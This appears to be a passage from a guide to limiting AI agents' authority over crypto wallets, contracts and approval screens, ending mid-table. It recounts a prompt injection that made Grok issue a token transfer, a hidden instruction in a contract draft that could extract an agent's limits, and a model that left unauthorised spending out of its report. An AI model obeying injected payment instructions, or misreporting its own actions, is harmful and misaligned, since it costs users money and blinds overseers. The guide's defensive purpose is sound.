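AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on crypto markets. On 18 March 2025, it sent an attacker about 55 ETH, Ethereum's own coin, then worth about $100,000 (The Block, *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*, 2025). The agent's account posted that it "got baited" into sending the money. Its maintainer denied that anyone had tricked the agent and blamed unauthorised access to a dashboard, according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. Either way, two replies were enough to send the whole sum, so the wallet had no effective limit on a single transfer. A $100 limit in the wallet's code would have capped the two transfers at $200 in total, provided nobody could raise it from the same dashboard.

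The trading agent Lobstar Wilde lost more on paper, though nobody attacked its wallet. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave it $50,000 in cryptocurrency in February 2026 and told it to make no mistakes. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent it 5 percent of the supply. When a man asked for help with a medical bill, the agent tried to send him about $300 worth of the token but sent its entire holding, then worth about $441,000.

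Pash, in a retrospective, attributes the error to a crash that erased the agent's record of the original gift. The agent bought a few tokens, checked its balance, and mistook the whole balance for the new purchase. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, describes a bot error that sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, and values the tokens at only about $250,000. Edge & Node, a blockchain software company, says the missing control was a hard limit on transaction size. That limit would have worked under either explanation.

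In May 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to make Grok, xAI's chatbot, issue a transfer instruction to Bankr, a service that provides wallets to accounts on the social network X. Three billion DRB tokens left Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts their value at nearly $174,000. *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, puts it between $150,000 and $200,000.

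Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and its founder said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. So there was nobody to approve a large transfer, and no list of approved recipients stopped it. The attacker returned about 80 percent of the money. A group representing the token's community says he offered to do so only after they had obtained his personal details. Bankr has since added controls, including a switch that disables actions triggered by replies on X, but users have to turn them on.

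### Five ways to divide the authority

The user can divide control of a wallet in several ways, and can combine them.

| Arrangement | Who can move what | Who can stop a payment | If someone steals the agent's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned transaction | The user can move everything. The agent only prepares transactions | The user, by not signing | The agent has no key to steal |
| Separate small wallet | The agent can move everything in that wallet and nothing else | Usually nobody, once the agent has sent it | The thief can take the balance and anything that arrives later |
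| Two of three signatures, with one key held by the agent and two by the user | The agent needs the user. The user can move everything with both keys | The user, by withholding a signature | The thief can propose payments but can't send them. The user replaces the stolen key |
| Smart account with a session key | The agent can move what its permission allows. The user can move everything | The account's code refuses anything outside the permission, and the user can revoke it | The thief can spend what the permission allows until it expires or the user revokes it |
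| Time delay | The agent can schedule a transfer, which goes through after the delay | The user, by cancelling in time | The thief gets the money if nobody cancels |

At the preparation level, which was chosen for the bakery's rare token purchase, the agent prepares a crypto transaction and leaves it for the user to sign. This protects the user only if the wallet clearly shows what signing will do.

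A separate wallet needs no special software, and the most the user can lose is what's in it. But that amount can grow. Most of what Lobstar Wilde gave away came from strangers, so the wallet held more than the $50,000 Pash had decided to risk. The user should regularly move any surplus out. Automatic top-ups cause a similar problem, because a $300 wallet that refills whenever it's empty doesn't limit the total loss.

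A wallet that requires signatures from both the user and the agent lets the user approve each action, and the agent can't skip that approval. *EIP-7702*, by the smart account provider Safe, lists multiple owners and signing thresholds among the features a smart account can support. The keys have to be kept in different places, because an agent running on the laptop that holds the user's key may be able to use both. Gong and colleagues point out that the signatures prove only that the required keys signed, not that anyone understood the transaction.

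### How a session key works

A session key is a separate key with restricted powers, the closest crypto equivalent of scoped access at a bank. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard way for an app to request one from a wallet. The proposal is still a draft, but wallets already use it.

TokenPocket, a wallet provider, uses a 10 USDT monthly subscription to explain the steps. USDT is a stablecoin, a token designed to stay worth one dollar.

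1. The agent asks the user's wallet for permission to spend 10 USDT a month.
2. The user reviews the request and signs it.
3. The agent uses a separate session account to make each payment, and the user doesn't have to sign again.

In MetaMask's version, which requires wallet release 13.23.0 or later, a session account can exist solely to request and use permissions. It holds no tokens, so a thief who steals its key gets only the remaining allowance. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives an example of execution under a mandate with a daily cap, in which an app can spend 10 USDC, another dollar stablecoin, on ETH each day without asking.

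A wallet can support the standard without offering a particular limit. The Ethereum Improvement Proposals text leaves the list of permission types open, so an app and a wallet can use any type they both support. MetaMask's *Wallet Client actions reference* shows one type with an allowance that renews every period and another that releases coins continuously, along with a rule for expiry. A user who also wants to restrict payments to approved recipients or cap the size of each payment has to check that the wallet offers those limits.

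A user who sets a 10 USDC allowance should also check which software would block the agent from spending more. Eco, a crypto company, explains that ERC-7715 covers only the request for permission. A second draft standard, ERC-7710, covers how the wallet records its approval on the blockchain, and add-on modules in the smart account enforce the rules when the agent tries to pay. But some wallets use ERC-7715 without ERC-7710 and, as Eco notes elsewhere, may store the permission off the blockchain. The limit may then depend on the wallet company's own systems.

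### When the original key still works

Many people already have an ordinary account with a single key. Since an Ethereum upgrade in 2025, they can attach smart-account code to it through a standard called EIP-7702, without moving their tokens. But Safe warns that the original private key keeps full control of the account. Even if the new code requires two of three signatures, anyone with the original key can still send everything with that key alone.

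*EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024), a draft, proposes a way to switch off the original key's authority. But some tokens check signatures themselves and would still accept one from that key.

An agent should never receive the original key, even if the account has a spending limit. It should get a new session key, and the user should keep the original somewhere the agent can't reach. For a larger sum, it is safer to move the tokens to a new smart account that has never had a single key with full control.

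### A $20,000 wallet with four limits

Suppose a smart account holds $20,000 in a dollar stablecoin, and the agent has a session key. The agent can send up to $100 at a time, and up to $300 in any 24 hours, to recipients the user has approved. Anything larger waits 24 hours, and the user can cancel it during that time.

The most the user can lose depends on how soon they notice a problem and on what happens if they don't respond to a large transfer. The table shows the worst case, in which every payment is unwanted and the user recovers none of the money.

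| When the user notices and stops the agent | Large transfers go through unless the user cancels | Large transfers also need the user's signature |
|---|---|---|
| After 23 hours | $300 | $300 |
| After 25 hours | $20,000 | $600 |
| After 167 hours, an hour short of a week | $20,000 | $2,100 |

Two hours make a difference of $19,700 in the middle column because, with only a delay, a transfer goes through unless the user stops it. A user who checks the wallet once a day will sometimes check late, for example after a long flight. If a signature is also required, a missed alert holds up a payment instead of releasing the whole balance. If the user wants large transfers to go through without a signature, the delay should be much longer than their longest likely absence.

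A cap that reset at midnight would instead let the agent send $600 within 23 hours and $2,400 within the week.

The list of approved recipients may reduce these losses further. If it also applies to large transfers, and only the user can add to it, a thief who steals the agent's key can't send money to their own account. The losses would then come from payments to the wrong supplier or duplicate payments to the right one, and the supplier may return some of that money.

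As with the household's mandate, raising a limit should be at least as hard as making a large payment. Gong and colleagues suggest a time delay and additional approvals for large increases in an agent's authority. Without these safeguards, someone who controls the settings could raise both the $100 ceiling and the $300 cap to $20,000 and send everything at once.

The user also needs a way to detect unauthorised spending without relying on the agent. OpenAI's model left its unauthorised spending out of its report, and nobody found it for 91 days. At $300 a day, the $20,000 would be gone on the 67th day. Alerts should therefore come from the wallet or a service that monitors the blockchain, and go to a device the agent can't control.

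### Approvals and prices can defeat the limits

All of these figures hold only if the software counts everything that puts money at risk, and it may miss token approvals. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, an approval lets another address take tokens from the user's account later, up to a stated amount. Exchanges use approvals to collect the tokens a customer is selling. Signing an approval moves no tokens, so a limit that counts only transfers will count it as zero.

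Suppose the agent is spending $50 at an exchange and grants the exchange's contract an unlimited approval. The payment is below the $100 ceiling, but the contract can now take the full $20,000. Revoking the agent's session key doesn't cancel the approval, because the token's contract stores it.

In June 2026, a user lost 1,904,513 FXRP tokens after signing an unlimited approval on a fraudulent site, according to Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026). He put the loss at about $2.1 million. ChatGPT had given him the link when he asked where to exchange a token. Restricting an agent's key would not have helped, because ChatGPT could only give advice and the user signed the approval himself, but a wallet that refused unlimited approvals might have prevented the loss. When an agent can use a wallet, the wallet should count any amount the agent approves as already spent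 and allow approvals only to contracts on an allowlist.

If the limits are stated in coins, their dollar value changes with the price. When a coin costs $2,000, the user might write the $100 ceiling as 0.05 coins and the $300 daily cap as 0.15. If the price then doubles, the agent can send $200 at a time and $600 a day, although nobody has changed the mandate. The problem is worse with a thinly traded token. The man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them for about $40,000, and the same number of tokens was later worth almost $550,000.

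Stating the limit in dollars only partly solves this. The wallet then needs a price for the coin, and if that price is a tenth of the true one, a $100 limit lets through coins worth $1,000. It is safer to set one limit in dollars and another in coins, and apply whichever is lower. Keeping the agent's money in a stablecoin avoids most of the problem while the stablecoin holds its value.

### x402 payments and the August 2026 ledger test

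Some agents need a wallet mainly for very small purchases, such as a single database query. The x402 payment protocol, started by Coinbase, is designed for these. When the agent requests a page or a piece of data, the server replies with 402, the web's standard code for "payment required", and instructions for paying. The agent pays and repeats the request. Mao and colleagues explain that the buyer doesn't need an existing billing relationship with the seller.

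Gong and colleagues, who proposed separating an agent's reasoning from its authority to pay, tested how much an outsider can learn about such payments from the public record. In August 2026 they collected 1,700 recent transactions on Base, a blockchain closely tied to Ethereum. The transactions came from 18 publicly listed addresses of facilitators, the services that submit x402 payments. Of these, 1,507 had succeeded, and 1,193 matched the candidate rule, which required a successful USDC transfer with a particular type of signed authorisation.

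The 1,193 payments totalled about $471. The median was 10 cents and the largest was $25, so a ceiling of $100 per payment would not have stopped any of them. An agent that buys data this way could have a ceiling of $1 per payment and a cap of a few dollars a day, and would rarely need to interrupt its user.

The test doesn't show how widely agents use x402. The sample was not random, and one recipient accounted for 61 percent of the matching payments. The x402 website displayed 75.41 million transactions over 30 days, but a blockchain address doesn't show whether an AI agent, an ordinary script or a person made a payment. One person may also control both the payer and the recipient.

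For each matching payment, anyone can verify the payer's address, the recipient, the amount, the period in which the authorisation was valid, and whether the transfer succeeded. These details show that a key authorised the payment, but not whether the user wanted it. A $100 payment from the example wallet would look the same whether the user had ordered something, the agent had misunderstood a request, or a thief had the session key. The ledger also doesn't show whether the seller delivered the data. The user needs off-chain records of the mandate, the agent's proposal and the seller's response to settle such questions later. Adding a hash of those records to the transaction would make later changes to them detectable.

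## Letting an agent draft, negotiate and sign contracts

Although an agent needs a key to move tokens, it may need only an email account to commit its user to a contract. Most contracts don't require any particular form, so a reply of "agreed" can conclude one. Withholding the signing tool therefore doesn't stop a negotiating agent from making a deal.

### Seven steps and which of them bind

Suppose a café chain wants the bakery to make its own-brand cakes. Before sharing its recipes, the chain asks for a confidentiality agreement, in which each side promises to keep the other's information secret. The owner could let the agent handle any of seven steps.

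| Step | What the agent does | Can this bind the bakery? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | Reads the chain's draft and reports on it | No |
| Drafting | Writes a version for the owner | No, as long as only the owner sees it |
| Proposing changes | Asks the chain for three years instead of five | Yes, if the message is complete enough for the chain to accept as it stands |
| Sending an offer | Sends full terms and invites the chain to accept | Yes, once the chain accepts |
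| Accepting | Replies "agreed" or clicks a button | Yes, immediately |
| Signing | Adds the owner's name or electronic signature | Yes, and it leaves the clearest evidence |
| Exercising rights later | Renews or ends the agreement, or waives a breach | Yes, because it changes what the two sides owe each other |

Proposing a change can also lose the bakery the offer it already has. In common-law countries such as the US and England, a counteroffer normally rejects the original offer. If the agent asks for three years and the chain refuses, the bakery can no longer insist on the five-year version.

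An offer can also outlast the agent that sent it. FindLaw's *Legal Issues in Contracting on the Internet* explains that an offer stays open until withdrawn, although in practice it also lapses after a reasonable time. If the agent sends the chain an offer on Monday, the owner shuts the agent down on Tuesday, and the chain accepts on Wednesday, the bakery probably has a contract. Every offer the agent sends should therefore expire within a few days, and an owner who revokes the agent's authority should also withdraw its open offers.

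Many contracts renew unless one side gives notice by a certain date, so an agent in charge of renewals can commit the bakery to another year just by missing that deadline. The owner should keep notice deadlines in a separate calendar.

### When a click or an email is enough

E-SIGN, the US federal law on electronic signatures, defines a signature as a sound, symbol or process attached to a contract that a person adopts with the intent to sign, according to the text on OpenJurist. A name typed at the end of an email can meet this definition.

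Whether a click binds someone depends largely on what the screen showed them. Troutman Pepper (2021) describes a case in which a court found sufficient notice because the user had to click a button stating that they agreed to the website's terms. Terms may not be enforceable if they don't make clear that the user is entering a binding agreement. Courts have generally been unsympathetic to people who complain that they couldn't read the terms on a phone.

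These cases assume that a person was looking at the screen. When an agent clicks, the user may never see the button or the terms, though the agent may have processed every word. The user could argue that they had no notice, and the business could reply that the user's own software processed the terms more thoroughly than most customers do. The business seems to have the better argument, since US law already accepts contracts that no person has reviewed.

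### Electronic-agent law in the US

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute for US states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers automated transactions, and the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* gives that state's version. Two electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, for example when the person takes an action that they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the deal.

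So if the bakery's agent and the chain's agent exchange drafts overnight and settle on one, the owner can't get out of the agreement just by showing that everyone was asleep.

Section 101(h) of E-SIGN applies a similar rule to interstate and foreign commerce. A contract doesn't lose legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's actions are "legally attributable" to the person whom the contract would bind. TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, points out that the statute never defines this phrase. For example, if the owner told the agent to accept no more than $15,000 of liability and it accepted $50,000, the statute doesn't settle whether that acceptance is attributable to the owner.

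### The UN model law and the European consumer rules

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the UN's trade-law commission adopted in July 2024, addresses attribution more directly. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it. It covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and the latter include most AI agents.

Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated action. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person can't avoid attribution just because the outcome was unexpected.

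Article 8, which countries may leave out, offers a narrow way to escape an unexpected action. The other party can't rely on it if two conditions both hold:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose the chain proposes a liability limit of $15,000 and the bakery's agent answers with $150,000. The owner had no reason to expect this and the chain should suspect an error, so under article 8 the chain probably couldn't enforce the higher figure. If the chain asks for $50,000 and the agent agrees, the chain may see nothing unusual, in which case article 8 doesn't help the bakery. The article can also remove a single term while leaving the rest of the contract in place.

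The European Law Institute (ELI), a non-profit that proposes legal reforms, has drafted rules that protect consumers more. Its members adopted them on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025), but they are still only a proposal. Article 6 requires the supplier of a digital assistant to let consumers confirm a contract or object to it, or to let them opt out entirely (*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, 2025). Confirmation amounts to per-action approval. Objection is closer to the delay on a crypto wallet, because the deal goes ahead unless the consumer steps in.

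Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. As the ELI describes it, this protection doesn't seem to depend on what the trader knew. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised concerns about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. Her objection is strong when the order looks ordinary. A shop that receives an order for a $600 sofa can't tell that the customer's assistant misunderstood, whereas the customer chose the assistant and its supplier built it. The supplier could bear the loss instead, but Tang also worried that too much liability would discourage suppliers from innovating.

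### Whose knowledge counts in Quoine v B2C2

Courts sometimes release a party from a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake. This rule is harder to apply when two programs made the deal and no person knew about it at the time. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

On 19 April 2017, the trading firm B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin on Quoine's exchange at about 250 times the normal rate, according to Asia Law Network. B2C2's program was set to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each if the exchange's list of orders became empty or abnormally thin. Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to several critical systems, so its platform forcibly closed other customers' positions and placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price, when the only offers left were B2C2's. Quoine later reversed the trades, although its terms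 called filled orders "irreversible". B2C2 sued, and Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges found the exchange liable.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake that cancelled the contracts. Under Singapore common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside in equity, a body of rules meant to prevent unfair results, if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

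Since no person had made the trades, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the code, and at anything he or the person running it learned before the contract was formed. The defence required that the programmer knew, or had reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and that he was trying to exploit the mistake. The majority found that B2C2's programmer did not have this knowledge.

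The buyers' mistake was also of the wrong kind, because it was about the circumstances of the contract and not its terms. They wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, but the price was what both programs had been designed to produce.

Judge Mance dissented. According to the Singapore Law Review, he would have allowed a court to set the contract aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances. His test is easier to apply to AI agents because the court doesn't have to reconstruct what a programmer was thinking. However, it makes automated trades less final, and people who trade through software have reason to want completed trades to stand.

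The majority's reasoning depends on the programs being deterministic, since the programmer's intentions then determine what the program does. But the developer of a general-purpose AI model knows nothing about the bakery or its cakes. It would be better to look at the owner's instructions, though they may not cover errors. Suppose the chain's agent offers $90,000 for a $9,000 order, and the bakery's agent logs "probably a typing error, accept quickly." No person knew of the mistake, so it's unclear whether the chain could rely on the defence. If the owner saw that log entry and let the agent accept anyway, the owner's knowledge would count under the Singapore court's approach.

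UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to judge the state of mind behind an automated action. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but UNCITRAL left the matter to judges.

### Why a private limit may not protect the user

Actual authority is the power a user has given an agent, expressly or by implication. In Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, an instruction to buy two concert tickets at up to $400 each gives express authority. The instruction "Order my regular grocery order every Sunday" also gives implied authority, because the agent needs some discretion to fill the order.

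Apparent authority depends on what the user's conduct leads other people to believe. Suppose the owner tells the agent never to accept more than $15,000 of liability. The agent has been agreeing terms with the chain from the owner's email address for months, and the bakery has honoured all of them. The chain now asks for $50,000 and the agent writes "agreed". The agent had no actual authority to accept that figure, but the chain couldn't see the instruction and had good reason to trust the agent's word. If the agent were an employee, the bakery would probably have to honour the deal, because the owner could have warned the chain about the limit and the chain had no way to discover it.

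How these principles apply to software is less certain. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply them to autonomous AI systems. UNCITRAL treats an automated system as a tool with no will or legal personality, so its output is attributed to the user regardless of the tool's authority. Under either approach, the bakery would have a weak defence if it relied on a limit the chain didn't know about. The owner might even fail the first condition of article 8. AI companies routinely warn that their products make mistakes, so the chain could argue that the owner should have expected one.

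The owner can fix much of this by telling the chain about the limit. The agent's first message could say, "This software can discuss terms but cannot accept them. Only a document signed by the owner binds the bakery." The chain then has little basis for believing that the agent can accept a deal. The notice must be easy to see, and the owner has to follow it. If the bakery keeps honouring deals that the agent accepts by email, the chain may reasonably conclude that the notice no longer applies.

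Businesses that often deal with each other can put the limits in a framework contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft wording, which neither the ELI nor UNCITRAL has yet adopted. Under the draft, each party by default bears the legal effects of its own system's actions. The parties can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome" and choose one of three definitions: an action outside the limits in the contract, one the parties could not reasonably expect, or one that deviates from the user's chosen settings.

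The definition based on the user's settings would release the owner from the $50,000 deal, even if the chain had never seen the $15,000 limit. The chain would therefore have reason to demand proof of the limit at the time of the deal, because the bakery could otherwise invent one after the deal went bad. Defining the limits in the contract is fairer to both sides.

The draft also offers a choice about whether the user must notify the other party when objecting to an unexpected outcome. One version releases the user without requiring notice, so they could wait to see whether the deal turned out well before objecting. Another keeps the user bound unless they object promptly. This prevents the user from waiting, but somebody at the bakery has to read what the agent has agreed to. The second version is therefore better for a business that checks its agent's work every day and worse for one that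 doesn't.

A framework contract can't help with the bakery's first agreement with the chain. A confidentiality agreement usually comes before any other contract, so the owner has to rely on the notice in the email.

### Draft, negotiate or sign

Letting the agent only draft is the safest arrangement, because nothing it writes has any effect until the owner sends it. The agent can still do most of the work, such as comparing a ten-page draft with the bakery's usual terms. This arrangement fails if the owner sends the draft without reading it, or if the agent works in the owner's ordinary mailbox, where it can also send messages. The agent's access should let it save a draft but not send one.

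The owner could instead let the agent negotiate by proposing clauses from an approved list. The owner would still accept the final version. This saves the owner several rounds of email, and every proposal is one the bakery could accept. The main weakness is that the chain can discover the bakery's limits. If the agent always moves from two years to three when the chain says no, the chain will learn to refuse two. A hidden instruction in the chain's draft might also get the agent to reveal the highest liability it can accept. The owner can prevent that leak by keeping the outer limits in the independent check and giving the model only its opening positions. The chain can still probe by making one proposal after another, so the agent should also have a limit on rounds.

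Letting the agent sign under a mandate makes sense only for large numbers of nearly identical contracts. If the owner's time is worth $30 an hour and a confidentiality agreement takes 20 minutes to read, skipping the reading saves $10. If a bad agreement could cost $15,000, reading is worthwhile if it prevents that loss more than once in 1,500 agreements. The bakery signs perhaps three a year and would save $30. A company that signs 2,000 a year would save $20,000, and it can afford to build and test proper checks.

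An agent that signs contracts can also pick the wrong counterparty. It might negotiate good terms with "Café Holdings LLC", a shell company whose name resembles that of the café chain the owner meant to deal with. The signing tool should accept only counterparties whose identity a person has confirmed. It should also use the agent's own signing account, because a signature from the owner's account suggests that the owner read and signed the document personally.

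### A confidentiality agreement with preset positions

Suppose the owner still wants to let the agent conclude this one kind of agreement. The bakery is in Oregon, the chain is in Washington, and the bakery has about $30,000 in the bank. The owner sets positions on three terms.

| Term | The agent opens with | The agent may accept | The owner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two years from signing | One to three years from signing | Any other length, or a period that starts at a different time |
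| Governing law | Oregon | Oregon or Washington | Any other law |
| Liability | Proven losses, up to $10,000 for each side | The same wording, up to $15,000 | A higher limit, no limit, a fixed penalty, or different limits for the two sides |

The owner also lets the agent concede at most two of the three terms in any one agreement. This limit works like a cumulative cap, since several small concessions can add up to a poor contract.

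| The chain's counteroffer | What the agent does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, Oregon law, $10,000 | Accepts | One concession, within the range |
| Two years, Washington law, $15,000 | Accepts | Two concessions, both within the range |
| Three years, Washington law, $15,000 | Refers it to the owner | Each term is acceptable, but there are three concessions |
| Five years, Oregon law, $10,000 | Proposes three years once, then refers it | The duration is too long |
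| Two years, Oregon law, $10,000 "except for breach of confidentiality" | Refers it | The exception removes the limit |
| The opening terms, plus a promise not to bake for other cafés for two years | Refers it | The owner has not approved this clause |

The exception for breach of confidentiality is easy to miss, but it would make the $10,000 limit apply to almost nothing, because nearly every claim under a confidentiality agreement is for breach of confidentiality. A program that extracts only the number would find "$10,000" and accept the clause, so the check has to compare the whole clause.

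It can do this in five steps, none of which relies on the model's judgment.

1. Ordinary software compares the chain's version, clause by clause, with the text the owner approved. Only the duration, the governing law and the liability limit may vary.
2. It checks that each of these is within the owner's range and counts the concessions.
3. It blocks acceptance if any wording is left over or any approved clause is missing.
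4. It shows the owner the difference beside the approved text.
5. If everything matches, it releases that exact document to the signing tool, which refuses any other version.

The promise not to bake for other cafés fails at the third step because it matches nothing on the list, so the software doesn't need to understand what it means. Checking for missing clauses is just as important. A confidentiality agreement normally excludes information the recipient already had. If the chain deletes that exclusion, it could later claim that the bakery's own sponge recipe was a secret the chain had shared.

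The same check must cover the agent's emails, or the agent could reply "agreed" to a version that the signing tool would refuse to sign. The simplest solution is to let the agent send only fixed messages, such as "we propose the attached version" and "the owner will reply", until the document has passed the check.

One serious limit of the comparison is that an approved clause can refer to something outside the document, such as a supplier policy on the chain's website, which the chain may later rewrite. Under article 6 of UNCITRAL's model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because its terms draw on information that changes. The owner should therefore keep clauses that link or refer to other documents off the approved list.

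The other limit is that the method works only on the bakery's own template. A large chain will often insist on its own template, and then almost every sentence differs, so the whole document goes to the owner. An AI model can still match the chain's clauses to the bakery's positions and point out differences, but its report is advice and shouldn't trigger a signature.

The owner can test how well the model reviews contracts by taking 20 old agreements, altering one clause in each, and counting how many of the changes the model finds. Even if the model finds all 20, the owner can be 95 percent confident only that it misses fewer than about one in seven such changes. The result is also weak evidence about kinds of change the owner didn't include.

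### Where legal advice is reserved to lawyers

Limiting an agent to advice keeps it from binding the bakery, but in some places the advice itself raises a legal problem. US states generally reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers, and applying the law to a particular person's situation can count as practice, though the boundaries vary by state. People may usually draft and sign their own contracts, so the restriction mainly affects the company that supplies the agent. England reserves fewer activities, such as conducting litigation, and ordinary advice about a contract is not one of them.

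The bakery's agent can more safely report that the promise not to bake for other cafés isn't on the approved list than tell the owner whether an Oregon court would enforce that promise, which is much closer to legal advice. The owner has good reason to ask a lawyer anyway, since the promise could lose the bakery two years of orders from other cafés.

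## Designing approval, override and revocation

Every limit described so far sends the hard cases to a person. The bakery's owner approves new suppliers and payments above $400, and reads any contract clause the software couldn't match. This protects the bakery only if the owner considers each case, which an approval button doesn't ensure. Mills defines meaningful human control as the ability to exercise "real understanding, authority and intervention", so an owner who taps "approve" without reading has the authority but lacks the understanding.

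### How often people catch a bad request

Most of the data on approval comes from programming. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62 percent of users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips all approvals, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced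 users give the agent more freedom.

An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove carelessness, because at least 97 percent of the requests may have been fine. A controlled experiment by Anthropic tested reviewers more directly. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

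Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated check its default. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so people guarding their own money may well do better. Payment requests are easier to judge than shell commands, and a household gets a few a week rather than dozens a day. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans, which suggests that people object more often when a request is readable and important.

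Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something closer to household spending. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the request. They refused an unrequested $12 insurance policy and a $25 lounge pass about two-thirds of the time.

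That is close to the 60 percent catch rate assumed for the bakery. However, the description of each action clearly showed the unrequested purchase, whereas a thief's account number looks like any other. Some participants may also have approved the insurance because they wanted it.

Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made later requests feel safer, but the study can't establish that. Participants reported a high sense of control under every design, so that feeling is poor evidence of actual control.

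Experience doesn't necessarily teach people when to distrust an AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 21 percent of the time and a consistently right one 67 percent. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48 percent of the time. Psychologists were studying misplaced reliance on automation in the 1990s, but those systems couldn't hold a conversation to defend their advice.

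People don't always follow AI advice fully. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed each of them one of two AI recommendations. About 81 percent changed their portfolio, but the two groups' final portfolios differed by only 37 percent as much as the recommendations did. The experiment ran in spring 2024, with models that are now old. Participants had also made their own choice before they saw the advice, which people using an approval screen are rarely asked to do.

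### What a lower catch rate does to the threshold

The bakery's approval threshold was $417 on the assumption that the owner catches 60 percent of wrong payments. If requests multiply and the owner catches only 10 percent, the threshold becomes

$0.50 / (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2) = $2,500.

The other assumptions in the table are unchanged: a review costs 50 cents, one payment in a hundred is wrong, and the bakery recovers 80 percent of a wrong payment. Without review, the expected loss on a $10,000 payment is $20.

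| Share of wrong payments the owner catches | Approval is worth its cost above | Expected loss that approval removes from a $10,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $417 | $12.00 |
| 17%, as early in the coding sessions | $1,471 | $3.40 |
| 10% | $2,500 | $2.00 |
| 5%, as after 50 coding requests | $5,000 | $1.00 |

At a 10 percent catch rate, reviewing a $400 payment saves 8 cents on average and costs 50 cents. The $10,000 payment is still worth reviewing, but the review provides only a sixth of the protection the owner was counting on.

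Careless approval is also quick, which makes the threshold misleading. If the owner taps "approve" after five seconds, the review costs about 4 cents and the threshold falls to $208, but nine in ten wrong payments still go through. The owner should consider the remaining loss as well as the threshold.

Asking the owner to approve fewer payments can protect more money if the owner catches more of the errors in the payments they do review. Suppose a business makes 36 payments of $100 and four of $1,000 in a week. If the owner reviews all 40 and catches 10 percent of the errors, the reviews cost $20 and save $1.52. If the owner reviews only the four large payments and catches 60 percent of the errors in them, the reviews cost $2 and save $4.80. Payments to new payees still need approval at any amount.

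The owner could estimate how often they catch wrong requests by having someone add a few fake ones each month, which the bank would refuse to pay even if the owner approved them. A few tests won't give a precise rate, but an owner who approves three fakes in a row has reason to suspect they are missing real errors too.

### An approval screen built from the transaction

Suppose the flour mill has moved to a new bank. The owner has phoned the mill and entered the new account number, and the agent now proposes the first payment to that account. The approval screen should show the following.

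| Part of the screen | What the owner sees |
|---|---|
| Exact recipient and amount | $2,850.00 to the flour mill, with the full account number and the account holder's name if the bank can confirm it |
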